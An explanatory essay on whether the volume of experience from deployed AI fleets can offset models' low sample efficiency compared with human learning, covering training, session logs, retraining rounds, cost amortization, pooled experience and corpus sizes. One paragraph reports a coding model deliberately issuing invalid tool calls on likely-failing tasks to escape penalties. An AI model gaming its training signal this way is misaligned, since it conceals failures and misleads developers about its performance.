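# How much experience deployed AI systems generate, compared with a human lifetime of learning

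## How AI models learn, and what their use leaves behind

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and coding assistants such as Claude Code run on these models. Companies run many copies of the same model at once, and all the copies serving users at a given time make up its fleet. A large fleet processes more text in a day than anyone could read in a lifetime, but models need many more examples than people do to learn a skill. Whether the amount of text can make up for this depends on how a model learns and on what happens to its experience (the text it handles and the tasks it attempts) after a session ends.

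### Tokens, weights and training

A token is a small piece of text, either a short word or a fragment of a longer one. On average it is about three quarters of an English word, so 1,000 tokens are about 750 words. A model consists of its weights, billions of numbers that together determine the probability of each possible next token after any given text. Training changes these numbers, and everything the model learns in training is stored in them.

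Most of the change happens in pretraining, the first stage of training. The training program takes a passage of text, stops at some point and checks what probability the model assigns to the token that comes next. The error is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is 2.3 if the model gave the right token a 10% chance and 0.7 if it gave 50%. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It repeats this over the whole pretraining corpus, which now runs to tens of trillions of tokens or more. Companies rarely give exact figures. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a disclosure form for the model Claude Opus 5, lists "more than 10 trillion" text tokens, the highest option on the form. The sources include web pages, licensed collections, printed texts and text written by other models, along with some chats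 and coding sessions of Anthropic's own users.

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts instead of existing text. A scoring rule turns the result of each attempt into a number, the reward, and the training program adjusts the weights so that actions with high rewards become more likely and those with low rewards less likely. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) gives a small worked example from Cursor, a code editor whose Tab model suggests the next edit while a programmer types. The reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25, which is +0.15 at a 40% chance and −0.15 at a 10% chance. Training on this reward pushes the model to show a suggestion when the chance exceeds 25% and show nothing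 otherwise, although nobody tells it the chance. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and takes account of the suggestion's size, among other things.

Pretraining provides more feedback per token than reinforcement learning, because it supplies the right answer at every token. In reinforcement learning, an attempt thousands of tokens long may receive only a single score, and the training program has to use many attempts to work out which actions led to it.

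Developers usually apply the methods one after the other. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes how Cursor built its coding model Composer 2.5 from the published weights of another model, Kimi 2.5. Cursor continued pretraining on a large collection of code, then used reinforcement learning in a simulated version of the setting where the model would later work. Improvements in capability increasingly come from the stages after pretraining, known as "post-training", according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of the International AI Safety Report.

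### Fixed weights and temporary learning

A model's weights normally stay fixed after release, so the last user of the day gets the same model as the first. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) gives a practical reason for this. Benchmark results, security reviews, customers' integration tests and sometimes an outside approval all refer to the exact file that was released, and none of them strictly applies once the weights change. The paper treats this loss as the main drawback of learning in deployment, ahead of computing time. It also proposes a way for a released file to keep learning, but marks one of the eight steps in its argument as still open. Keeping test results valid is harder with many copies, because copies that each changed their own weights would soon become different models, and a test of one would not cover the others.

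On June 12, 2026, Anthropic suspended access to two of its models because of US export controls, and it restored access on July 1. These events came after the cutoff of Opus 5's training data, so Anthropic added a notice about them to the model's system prompt, the instructions that precede every conversation. According to the notice, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes, the model has no other source of knowledge about the suspension.

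A copy holds what it picks up during a session in its context window, the text it can currently see. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares this window to working memory and gives a maximum of one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, for the company's larger models. The model itself retains nothing between turns of a conversation, so the software resends the whole conversation each turn and the model rereads it. A token read on ten successive turns therefore counts as ten processed tokens but only one new token.

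Models can adapt quickly within the context window. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) note in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* that when a user reports an error in generated code, the model can often find the fault and propose a fix after that one message. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, had a similar experience writing essays with a model. Its first suggestions were bad, but they became good after he rewrote several paragraphs himself and showed it the results. By the end of the session, the model had lost that understanding of his style.

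Saved notes preserve part of what a model learns during use. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users can write standing instructions in a file that the model reads at the start of every session. The model can also keep its own file of details such as the user's preferences, of which the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes load automatically. Researchers are working on richer versions. *Learning on the Job* (2026), for example, is about agents that learn from feedback in deployment while their weights stay frozen. Patel doubts that notes can teach a model very much. He compares them to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after one mistake and giving written instructions to the next, who has never played either. thezvi is less sure that notes are so limited, since a model can take in hundreds of thousands of tokens of instructions, look up far more, and build itself tools.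 They disagree about how much skill text can convey, but even a good note helps only the copies that read it, and notes about one customer's project ordinarily stay with that customer. For a lesson to reach every copy without anyone putting it in the context window, it has to be in the weights.

### One session with a coding agent

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to fix the failing tests in a web shop's checkout code. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent typically runs the test suite, reads the error output, searches for the relevant source files, reads them, edits the code and runs the tests again. Each step involves a tool call, in which the model writes a command, the software around it executes the command, and the result enters the context window. The model reads the result before choosing the next step.

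The programmer can intervene at any moment. Say she rejects the first edit and types that the discount must come off before tax. The agent rewrites the function, the tests pass, she accepts the new edit, and the agent commits it to the project's version history.

A trajectory is the full record of such a run, including its instructions, actions, tool results and outputs. An episode is one attempt at one task, from the request to an outcome. If the programmer then asks for a new payment page in the same session, a second episode begins.

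The trajectory ends up in more than one place. Claude Code writes every message, tool use and result to a plain text file on the programmer's own computer. Her employer can also collect a running account of the session on its own servers, and Anthropic documents what that account can contain:

| Moment in the session | What the employer's log can show |
|---|---|
| She sends the request | Time and length of the message; its wording only if the employer switches this on |
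| The agent runs the tests | Which tool ran, for how long, whether it succeeded, the type of error |
| The model responds | Tokens read, tokens written, tokens reread from a cache, estimated cost |
| The agent proposes an edit | Accepted or rejected, and whether a person or a preset rule decided |
| The agent commits the change | One more commit on the counter |

Each event is logged with an identifier for the prompt that led to it, so the employer can trace which request led to which error or edit. These logs belong to the customer. Anthropic has its own copy of the conversation because the model runs on remote servers, and every prompt and output has to pass through them. That copy, not the logs, can be used to train a later model if the company is allowed to keep and use it.

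### From a session log to a new model

Between the checkout session and a changed set of weights lie five steps: logging, filtering, scoring, training and release.

Anthropic normally keeps logs of Claude Code sessions for 30 days, or for five years if the user is a consumer who allows their data to improve future models, according to its *Data usage* page. If a user of its consumer products clicks the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, the company stores the entire conversation for up to five years, according to *Is my data used for model training?*.

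The company first filters out records it isn't allowed to use, then those that are unusable. Anthropic by default does not train its generative models on sessions under commercial terms, so our programmer's session is removed at this step if her employer has a business account. The remaining records can still be incomplete, because Anthropic excludes the raw content that a model pulls from connected services such as Google Drive. Kleine Buening and colleagues began with about 20,000 real conversations and dropped some 6,000 as unusable because the user never replied to the model's answer. They split the remaining 14,000 into about 50,000 interactions, each containing the conversation so far, the model's response and the user's next message.

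Filtering out bad examples carelessly can teach a model the wrong behavior. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor at first discarded every example in which its coding model Composer had issued an invalid tool call. Composer could therefore avoid a penalty by issuing an invalid call on a task it was likely to fail, and it learned to do so on purpose. Cursor fixed this by keeping the examples and scoring them as failures.

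Scoring turns what happened into a reward. In the checkout session, the rejected edit would count against the model and the accepted one in its favour. Most reactions are harder to interpret than a click on "reject", and there are several methods for scoring them. The training program then adjusts the weights, as in the Tab example. The standard calculation assumes that the actions came from the model being adjusted. Each update changes the model, so the old records no longer fit that assumption and, as Jain explains, Cursor has to give users the new version to collect fresh ones. Older logs are still of some use. Kleine Buening and colleagues improved several small open models with conversations that users had held with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, though the calculation was less exact.

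Before release, the company tests whether the new weights have become worse at anything. If they pass, they replace the old ones in every copy. This completes a retraining round, which is one cycle of collecting records from a fixed model, training on them and releasing the update. At Cursor, a round for Composer takes about five hours and uses billions of tokens from user sessions. Jackson and colleagues compared versions among users and found that the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and that dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These are a company's figures about its own product, and Jackson and colleagues do not report how many rounds produced the gains. They call the training signal noisy and say that progress takes large batches of data.

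Cursor's pace is unusual. Jain wrote in September 2025 that most providers release a new model only every few months. Some of these models are also trained from scratch. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) describes that model as neither a modification nor a fine-tune (a further training) of an earlier one. When a model is trained from scratch, the weight changes that came from people using an earlier model do not carry over directly. The new model learns from that use only if the company trains it on the records, or on something made from them.

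Outsiders cannot easily tell how often this happens. Kleine Buening and colleagues write that developers typically discard user interactions. Anthropic, however, confirms that it used some for Opus 5, from users who had agreed or had sent in feedback, and says that data from employees' use of internal versions may also be included. It doesn't say how much. AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's disclosure, criticizes it for not listing the services that supplied the user data.

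### Sample efficiency

The billions of tokens in a Cursor round suggest that models have low sample efficiency, which the volume of experience would have to offset. Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Suppose a new employee needs three corrections before she files invoices the way her firm wants, and a model needs 3,000 corrected examples in training to file them as reliably. The model then needs 1,000 times as much experience as she does, and this multiple is the sample-efficiency gap, *k*. These numbers are invented, and the real gap differs from skill to skill.

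Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks people learn on the job in much the same way that reinforcement learning works, by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. He thinks current models judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each adjustment, but he sees both as differences of degree that are shrinking.

Quantity might offset a difference of degree. If 3,000 copies of the invoice model each receive one correction in the same morning, together they have as many examples as the model needs, and after one round of retraining every copy can file invoices, though the employee would still have learned from only three examples. Patel himself expects that a model able to learn on the job as people do could combine the experience of all its copies across the economy, with dramatic results. Today's models do not learn that way, and for them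 the question is whether the volume of use can make up for slow learning.

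## The amortization argument and its two forms

People who argue that volume makes up for slow learning often treat two claims as one. The first, cost amortization, is that a company pays for training once and spreads the expense over every session in which someone uses the model. The second, pooled experience, is that many copies work at the same time and the company trains one model on all their records. Cost amortization works even if the company never looks at the records, but pooling depends on what the records contain and whether the company may use them. Evidence that amortization is profitable therefore does little to show that pooling works.

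### Spreading the cost of training

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Patel accepts that models learn very inefficiently and asks why that should matter to a business. He imagines a person with a learning disability who has to read all the public code on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer. Training this person would make no sense, because they would reach retirement age early in their education and, even if fully trained, could work on only one project at a time. But a company can train a model on that much code and then use it in billions of sessions, so the training can be "ludicrously inefficient" and still make business sense.

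Training is a fixed cost. If it costs *F* and users hold *N* sessions, each session has to earn back *F*/*N* on top of the cost of running the model. For example, a hypothetical $2 billion training run spread over 4 billion sessions adds 50 cents to each. If the model learned so inefficiently that the run cost $20 billion, each session's share would rise to $5, and it would take ten times as many sessions to bring it back to 50 cents. In this calculation, more sessions reduce the training cost per session, but the model doesn't learn from them.

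Patel's earlier essay *What fully automated firms will look like* applies the same reasoning to staff. A firm that runs thousands of copies of one model could sensibly give it PhDs in every relevant field, decades of business case studies and detailed knowledge of all the firm's systems. No single employee would live long enough to earn back the cost of that education.

Amortization fails when too few sessions need the skill. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, recalls a dinner at which a biologist described examining slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook image-classification problem and easy to train for. Patel thinks the reply missed what makes human workers valuable. Building one training program for the way this particular lab prepares its slides, then another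 for the lab's next small task, would not be worth the cost. He thinks every job involves a hundred tasks a day that require judgment and context learned at work, and that these tasks vary by person and by day.

How much of a job amortization can cover therefore depends on how much of the job consists of common tasks. Patel grants that much of the work of software engineers, analysts and accountants is common enough for companies to train for in advance, and he takes AI companies' revenue as a sign of how much such tasks are worth. But he also thinks software engineers deal daily with problems far from anything in the training data, and he would bet on more demand for engineers in 2028 than in 2026.

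One reply, which Patel describes and then disputes in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, is that a model can learn the uncommon parts within a session. On this view, training is a one-time cost, so what matters is how quickly the model learns from the text in its context window. If a new employee takes six months to become useful, a large enough context window might hold all six months of experience, and nobody would have to change the weights after release.

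Patel's doubts are partly about memory. Llama 3 70B stores about 320 kilobytes of working data for every token in its context. Its 70 billion weights take up 16 bits each, and it was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the weights hold only about 0.075 bits per training token, some 35 million times less. A model can learn quickly from its context partly because it keeps so much of it, and for the same reason, holding months of context takes a very large amount of memory. Newer designs compress the context, and Patel does not see architecture as the main obstacle. But he thinks lasting skill has to end up in the weights, where learning is slow.

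### Why twice the computing power could more than double output

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, has worked out what "train once, deploy many" implies for the scale of production. Its analysis divides a company's compute, the amount of calculation it can do, between training the model (*T*) and running copies of it (*I*, for inference).

The derivation starts from two assumptions. If the model stays the same, doubling *I* doubles output, because the company can run twice as many copies. The company can also divide training compute by some number *x* and keep output the same by multiplying inference compute by *x*<sup>*c*</sup>, where *c* is a constant. For example, it might have a weaker model make many attempts at each problem and keep the best.

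Now suppose the company cuts training compute from *T* to 1, so *x* = *T*. To keep output the same, it has to raise inference compute from *I* to *I* × *T*<sup>*c*</sup>. With training compute fixed at 1, output is proportional to inference compute, so it must be proportional to *I* × *T*<sup>*c*</sup>.

If the company doubles both *T* and *I*, output grows by a factor of 2 × 2<sup>*c*</sup>. Epoch AI's earlier research suggests, with substantial uncertainty, that *c* is around 1, which gives a factor of four. At *c* = 0.5 the factor would be about 2.8. In Epoch AI's example, a company begins with 10<sup>26</sup> operations for training and as many for inference. Running twice as many copies doubles its output. Doubling the training compute instead has the same effect, because the better model produces twice as much from the same inference compute. Doing both quadruples output for twice the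 total compute.

A firm that doubles its human staff has to educate the new workers, but it can double its copies of an AI model without training the model again. Human economies can still have increasing returns, because more researchers make everyone else more productive, but Epoch AI points out that AI systems would benefit from both research and copying.

Training and inference compute can usually replace each other only over a few factors of ten. Epoch AI shows that returns still increase as long as the ratio of *T* to *I* stays within fixed bounds, though not forever, because producing a token always takes some minimum amount of computation. The analysis also holds prices constant, although so much extra output would probably lower them. Epoch AI then applies the result to an imaginary economy in which AI systems make computer chips, the chips never wear out and all output goes into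 making more of them. Each doubling of the chips also doubles training compute and multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>*c*</sup>, so growth keeps accelerating. Epoch AI acknowledges that many of these assumptions are unrealistic.

None of this depends on what happens in the sessions, so Epoch AI's result would be the same if the company deleted every log. However, more training normally requires more data, and the calculation doesn't specify where that data would come from. Records from the fleet are one possible source.

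### Pooling what many copies learn

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton (2023) explains why digital models can share knowledge so efficiently. Thousands of identical copies can each study a different dataset and then average their weight changes. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in two copies. Learning from its own data would raise the weight by 0.04 in the first copy and lower it by 0.02 in the second. The average change is +0.01, so both copies move the weight to 0.51. Once they have done this for every weight, the copies are identical again, and each has learned from data that only the other saw.

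Averaging works because each weight in one copy has an exact counterpart in the other. Hinton contrasts this with analog hardware, in which learning uses the quirks of one particular device. When that device breaks, what it learned is lost unless a newer device has learned to imitate its outputs. He compares this imitation to education, which he calls slow and painful.

Hinton says this sharing is why chatbots such as GPT-4 can learn thousands of times more than any one person. But his example is about training, when the copies run on the company's machines and process data it has already collected. Copies that serve users have fixed weights, so there are no weight changes to average. To pool what these copies encounter, the company has to train centrally on their records.

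Future copies might also learn separately and combine what they learned afterwards. The researcher Beren Millidge suggested to Patel that agents could specialize in different jobs and bring what they learned back to a "hive mind" model. That model would learn from them in batches by distillation, which means training one model to reproduce the outputs of others. Distillation does not require the agents' weights to match, so it could still work after separate learning had made them different.

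Patel (2025) suggests that if a model already learned as people do, pooling might quickly produce a superintelligence in practice, without better algorithms. The harder case for pooling is a model that still learns slowly.

One reader defended that case in a comment under Patel's December essay. The reader agrees that current models need more practice data than people do, and asks Patel to think of the collective instead of the single agent. The collective might still need 1,000 times more data than a person to become good at something, but with tens of thousands of copies collecting it, the collective could learn new skills and jobs faster than people do. The exceptions are those it cannot practice in a thousand places at once, such as winning a war.

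The reader's argument relies on both the number of copies and the collective's ability to manage the collection intelligently. The collective might discover from trajectories and conversations with customers that it lacked some skill, then put the equivalent of thousands of engineers to work building environments to practice that skill. Ordinary session logs, by contrast, are a by-product of other people's work, and no one chose them for what they teach. The reader is therefore describing a more capable system than today's fleets, and its success would not show that today's logs are enough.

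For pooling to make a slow learner fast, several things have to be true together:

1. Many copies do the same kind of work during the same period.
2. The company can collect their records and has permission to train on them.
3. The records contain something worth learning, including signs of which attempts succeeded.
4. Different copies meet different situations, so their records do not merely repeat one another.
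5. Training on the combined records produces the skill, at some finite multiple of the experience a person needs.
6. The company sends the improved weights to every copy while the skill is still useful.

Cursor's Tab model comes close to meeting all of these. According to Patel, it handles more than 400 million requests a day and learns the same thing from each, namely which edits programmers accept. He knows of no model that keeps learning different things for different users in this way, because one user's sessions provide too little data. Millions of copies may therefore provide a lot of data about a skill that everyone needs but very little about the habits of a single office.

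Patel also complains that AI companies spend roughly 30–50% of their compute on inference and that this compute does almost nothing to improve their models. This is too strong as a general statement, since Cursor retrains on user sessions and Anthropic used some user data for Opus 5. But neither example shows that companies already pool most of the experience their deployed models generate.

### How long pooling would take

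The reader's comment gives a ratio of data to copies but no time. A simple formula turns the premises into a number of days:

**days to match a person = *kH* / (*M r u*)**

If a person needs *H* hours to learn a skill and the sample-efficiency gap is *k*, the model needs *kH* hours of experience. If *M* copies each do that kind of work for *r* hours a day, the fleet logs *Mr* hours a day, of which a share *u* is usable for training.

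Suppose a person learns a skill in 1,000 hours and a model needs 1,000 times as much experience, or a million hours. If 10,000 copies of the model work around the clock, they log 240,000 hours a day. They gather enough experience in about 4 days if every hour is usable (*u* = 1), or in about 417 days if only one hour in a hundred is usable (*u* = 0.01).

A person working 40 hours a week would take 25 weeks, or 175 days. The same fleet is about 42 times faster than the person or takes more than twice as long, depending only on *u*. The fleet and the person take the same time when about 2.4% of the fleet's hours are usable, which makes the 10,000 copies equivalent to about 240 copies with every hour usable.

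*H* affects how long the company has to wait but not who wins this race, because a longer apprenticeship delays the person and the fleet in the same proportion.

All these inputs are illustrative. Different kinds of evidence bear on each of them:

| Input | Value in the example | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| *k*, the sample-efficiency gap | 1,000 | How much text or practice people and models need for similar skills |
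| *H*, the hours a person needs | 1,000 | The length of training courses, apprenticeships and careers |
| *M*, copies doing that kind of work | 10,000 | Token volumes and counts of agent runs, broken down by task |
| *r*, hours each copy logs per day | 24 | How long agent runs last and how often copies stand idle |
| *u*, the usable share | 1 or 0.01 | Rules on user data, the quality of records, feedback signals and overlap between copies |

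A tenfold error in *k*, *M* or *u* changes the answer tenfold. The value of *k* is especially uncertain. Patel puts it anywhere from thousands to millions. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* objects to one of the usual comparisons, arguing that a teenager's thirty hours of driving lessons come after nearly two decades of other learning. If *k* is a million, the 10,000 copies in the example need more than 11 years even with every hour usable. Reducing that to the original 4 days would take 10 million copies.

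The formula also overstates the fleet's advantage in some ways. It counts only the time until the company has enough records, but the company still has to train on them, test the result and release it. Cursor's five-hour rounds add little to a wait of 4 days, but a company that releases a model every few months could spend far longer on those steps than on collecting the data. It also gives the millionth hour the same value as the first, although Patel expects each additional thousand copies to learn less than the thousand before. In the fleet's favor, an agent may do more work in an hour than a person does. Anyone using the formula for a real job would have to measure *r* in hours of human work, or compare episodes instead of hours.

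*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, proposes having 1,000 people in each job record their screens and wear head cameras for four months, which would yield some 300 years of experience per job. If *k* were 1,000, all those recordings would teach a model only as much as one person learns in about four months. Forethought expects far more from them because it assumes that AI systems will by then have invented learning methods at least as efficient as people's. Its forecast therefore depends more on reducing *k* than on the volume of recordings.

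Forethought also considers that companies might refuse to share their data, because a firm's private data may be what sets it apart from competitors, and an AI trained on that data could end up working for all of them. Forethought calls refusal the strong default today but expects many firms to accept an exclusive deal, in which the AI company trains a model on one firm's data and that model works only there. Such a deal would raise *u* by making more records usable, but *M* would count only the copies working inside that firm. With 50 copies instead of 10,000 and the other inputs unchanged, the fleet would need 833 days if every hour were usable. A competitor with its own exclusive deal would gain nothing from the result.

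## How much experience a person has, and how much more models need

Patel's highest estimate of the sample-efficiency gap, close to a million, comes from dividing the amount of text a leading model trains on by the number of words a person encounters while growing up. Both numbers can be roughly checked, but it is harder to say whether their ratio measures how well people and models learn. The ratio also covers a whole education, so it may be a poor guide to *k*, which concerns one skill.

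### Words from birth to adulthood

Patel assumes that people hear and read about 2,000 words an hour and take in some 200 million tokens by adulthood. At 16 waking hours a day, that is 11.7 million words a year and 210 million in 18 years, or 280 million tokens at three quarters of a word per token. His total is therefore a little low for that rate.

Studies of small children mostly point to fewer words. Much of the literature relies on measurements that Gilkerson and colleagues published in 2017. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) uses them to calculate about 13,000 words a day, or 19 million in the first four years. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) gives 2 to 7 million words a year. BabyLM is a competition to train language models on about as much text as a child gets, and its organizers rounded the amount up to 100 million words. *Manipulating language models'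 training data to study syntactic constraint learning* (2024) uses the same yearly range to calculate 26 to 91 million words by age 13.

Other estimates are higher. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) puts the figure at about 10 million words a year, and *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models* (2024) uses a million words a month as a soft upper bound for American children. An older estimate is far lower. Landauer and Dumais, whom *Effects of High-Order Co-occurrences on Word Semantic Similarities* (2008) cites, assumed 3,500 words a day. Extending each rate to age 18 gives the following totals:

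| Estimate | Words a year | Words by age 18 | Tokens by age 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer and Dumais | 1.3 million | 23 million | 31 million |
| Gilkerson and colleagues, low end | 2 million | 36 million | 48 million |
| Gilkerson and colleagues, high end | 7 million | 126 million | 168 million |
| *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* | 10 million | 180 million | 240 million |
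| Patel's 2,000 words an hour | 11.7 million | 210 million | 280 million |
| A million words a month | 12 million | 216 million | 288 million |

Gilkerson and colleagues studied children between 2 and 48 months old, so those totals assume that a teenager hears words at the same rate as a toddler. They also leave out most reading. Patel's figure of 200 million tokens is therefore reasonable, though toward the top of the range, and the calculations below use it. A person who grew up around few words might have had about 50 million.

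Even in 80 years, a person encountering 2,000 words an hour would take in only about 930 million words. BERT, a language model from 2018 that is tiny by current standards, was trained on more than 3 billion.

### Sensory data and working hours

Children also see, hear and touch things, and whether this closes the gap depends on the unit used to measure experience. One reader of *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* cites a 2024 paper's estimate that the senses gather about 10<sup>9</sup> bits a second. Eighteen years contain roughly 3.8 × 10<sup>8</sup> waking seconds, which makes about 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> bits, or 47 million gigabytes. The reader treats this as an upper bound because sensory data is extremely redundant; a wall, for example, looks the same from one second to the next.

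The post itself estimates visual input further along the pathway, at the optic nerve. Recordings from guinea pigs suggest that a human retina sends the brain only about 10 million bits a second. Over 12 years, with a small allowance for the second eye, this comes to 2.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits. A text corpus of 40 trillion tokens holds about 1.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> bits of information, at 4 bits per token, so a 12-year-old's eyes have delivered about 15 times as much.

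Patel instead converts input from all the senses into tokens and gets tens to hundreds of billions by adulthood. If the figure is 100 billion, a person takes in about 260 tokens per waking second, and the same 40-trillion-token corpus is 400 times as large as a childhood's input. The two calculations differ so much because nobody knows how many of the bits leaving the retina are worth learning from. Words are the firmer basis for comparison because people and models both receive them.

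Hours are a useful measure of experience for skills that people learn at work. Someone who works 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years works 80,000 hours. A child is awake for about 105,000 hours before turning 18.

### How large pretraining corpora are

Most recent reports on models with published weights give training corpora of 10 to 40 trillion tokens. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives about 10.6 trillion and *Motif 3* (2026) 12.5 trillion. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, lists 14.8 trillion for DeepSeek-V3, and *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* collects figures for three other models. These corpora are much larger than the one Hoffmann and colleagues used to train Chinchilla for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022).

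| Model | Training tokens | Multiple of a person's 200 million |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 1.4 trillion | 7,000 |
| Mellum2 | 10.6 trillion | 53,000 |
| Motif 3 | 12.5 trillion | 62,500 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.8 trillion | 74,000 |
| Llama 3.1 | 15 trillion | 75,000 |
| Qwen 3 | 36 trillion | 180,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 40 trillion | 200,000 |

Token counts from different models are not exactly comparable, because each model splits text into tokens in its own way. *Motif 3* estimates that its 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion with other models' tokenizers (the programs that do the splitting).

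A corpus of 10 to 100 trillion tokens has 50,000 to 500,000 times the number a person gets. Patel's "close to a million fold" would require either a corpus of 200 trillion tokens or a person who heard or read far fewer words. Llama 4 Scout's corpus is 830,000 times larger than the 48 million tokens that someone at the low end of the child-language measurements gets by age 18.

Some unpublished corpora may be that big. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model with 10 trillion parameters (weights) should train on 216 trillion tokens, and *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* considers 10 trillion a plausible guess for Anthropic's Claude Mythos. But the guess rests on rumor, and the projection comes from models that use all their parameters for every token, while some models use only a fraction (DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion). New text is also scarce. Kim,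 Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that each year web text grows by about 3% while companies quadruple the computing they use for pretraining.

### Prior knowledge and the senses

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that most of the gap comes from unfairly comparing people who have prior knowledge with models that start from random weights, as in the example of driving lessons.

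The post's main evidence is a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues, who had people play a simple platform game and then removed the cues players normally rely on. They turned meaningful objects into plain blocks, hid which surfaces could bear weight, made similar things look different, and rotated the game so that gravity pulled sideways. Each change slowed players down. When the researchers masked the main visual cues about objects all at once, the time to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. Players moved almost at random, and many said they resorted to memorizing the route. Most of the changes had little effect on a reinforcement-learning agent playing a smaller, related game, because it had no prior knowledge that ladders are for climbing or that spikes are harmful.

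The experiment shows that people's speed depends heavily on what they already know. But even in the hardest version, players still understood space and cause and effect, and knew that objects persist, so the results don't show that people without any prior knowledge would be as slow as an untrained network.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, accepts that comparing a teenager's driving lessons with a self-driving company's data is unfair. But he replies that nobody has a general learning algorithm that could learn from a childhood like the teenager's. If one existed, a company could let it roam virtual worlds, watch videos and read books for 18 years before its first driving lesson. The post's author agrees that some algorithmic ideas are missing but expects them to resemble existing ones.

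If prior learning helps people learn faster, children should learn more from each word they hear as they get older. Michael Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, tested this on 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months, using their parents' reports of the words they said. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word rise with age *t* in proportion to *t*<sup>κ</sup>. If κ is 1, doubling a child's age doubles the odds, so each word heard contributes equally at every age. Frank's estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3 across five datasets. At 10.6, doubling the age multiplies the odds by about 1,550. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" after hearing it a few times.

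Frank then trained GPT-2, an early language model, on up to 24 million words of speech to children, about as much as a three-year-old has heard. Its κ stayed near 1. The comparison is unusually fair because the models got similar language to children, in similar amounts. It gives some support to both sides. Prior learning does speed children up, but ordinary training on the words they hear doesn't produce the same acceleration. Frank's evidence is a statistical fit, and children's brains also mature during these years, so the evidence doesn't isolate the cause of the acceleration.

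Sensory data is a weaker explanation. Byrnes thinks over 99% of the data reaching the brain is visual, yet people born blind, and deafblind people, are about as intelligent as everyone else outside tasks that need the missing sense. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language and are fully capable too. These cases make it hard to argue that children's advantage over models comes from a large volume of sensory data. Some contact with the physical world may still matter, since a deafblind child handles objects and moves among them. Byrnes also points out that a fair count would include the images models train on.

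### What evolution could have supplied

People may also inherit some of their advantage. On this view, pretraining corresponds to hundreds of millions of years of evolution, so comparing it with a single childhood makes no sense. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes a more moderate view in a February 2026 interview, Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He accepts that there is a gap in sample efficiency, but places pretraining somewhere between evolution and human learning, because brains start with regions already wired to particular inputs and outputs.

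Patel objects that the genome is too small to hold a pretrained model. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins. (Its 3 billion base pairs carry at most two bits each, so 0.75 gigabytes would be closer.) A model with 5 trillion 16-bit parameters takes up 10,000 gigabytes. He thinks evolution instead found a good learning procedure, including the goals that guide learning, and that the brain's equivalent of weights has to form during life.

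The size argument rules out inheriting a corpus's worth of knowledge, but not inheriting short instructions with large effects. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* gives curiosity as an example. Many games reward a player so rarely that a reinforcement-learning agent never learns what to do. Agent57, which also received rewards for reaching unfamiliar situations, beat the standard human score on all 57 games in a well-known Atari set.

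### Learning from imagined experience

People can rehearse an action in their heads before trying it. In model-based reinforcement learning, a program similarly learns to predict the results of its actions, then practices on those predictions. EfficientZero V2 combines this with planning. After about two hours of real play on each of 26 Atari games, its median score was 1.29 times the human baseline. It beat people on 15 games, mostly fast ones with frequent rewards, but did badly on some that require long exploration. In Private Eye, it scored 100 points, compared with about 70,000 for a human.

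Byrnes doubts that this makes the comparison with people any closer. AlphaZero, a program for chess and similar games, trained on 40 million games against itself. If later work showed that it needed only 100 real games and could imagine the rest, he would still count all 40 million when comparing it with a person, because people have to imagine in real time, and someone replaying a chess game in their head takes in little else.

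The right count depends on its purpose. Byrnes wants to know how well the brain's algorithm works, so he includes imagined practice. For pooled experience, only real attempts count, because *kH* is the number of hours the fleet has to record. A company that could generate good imagined practice from each real session would reduce *k* but use more computing power. The post predicts that most gains in sample efficiency will come this way, but says that nobody has yet built a predictive model of the world broad enough to train a general-purpose language model inside it.

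### How much data a bigger model would save

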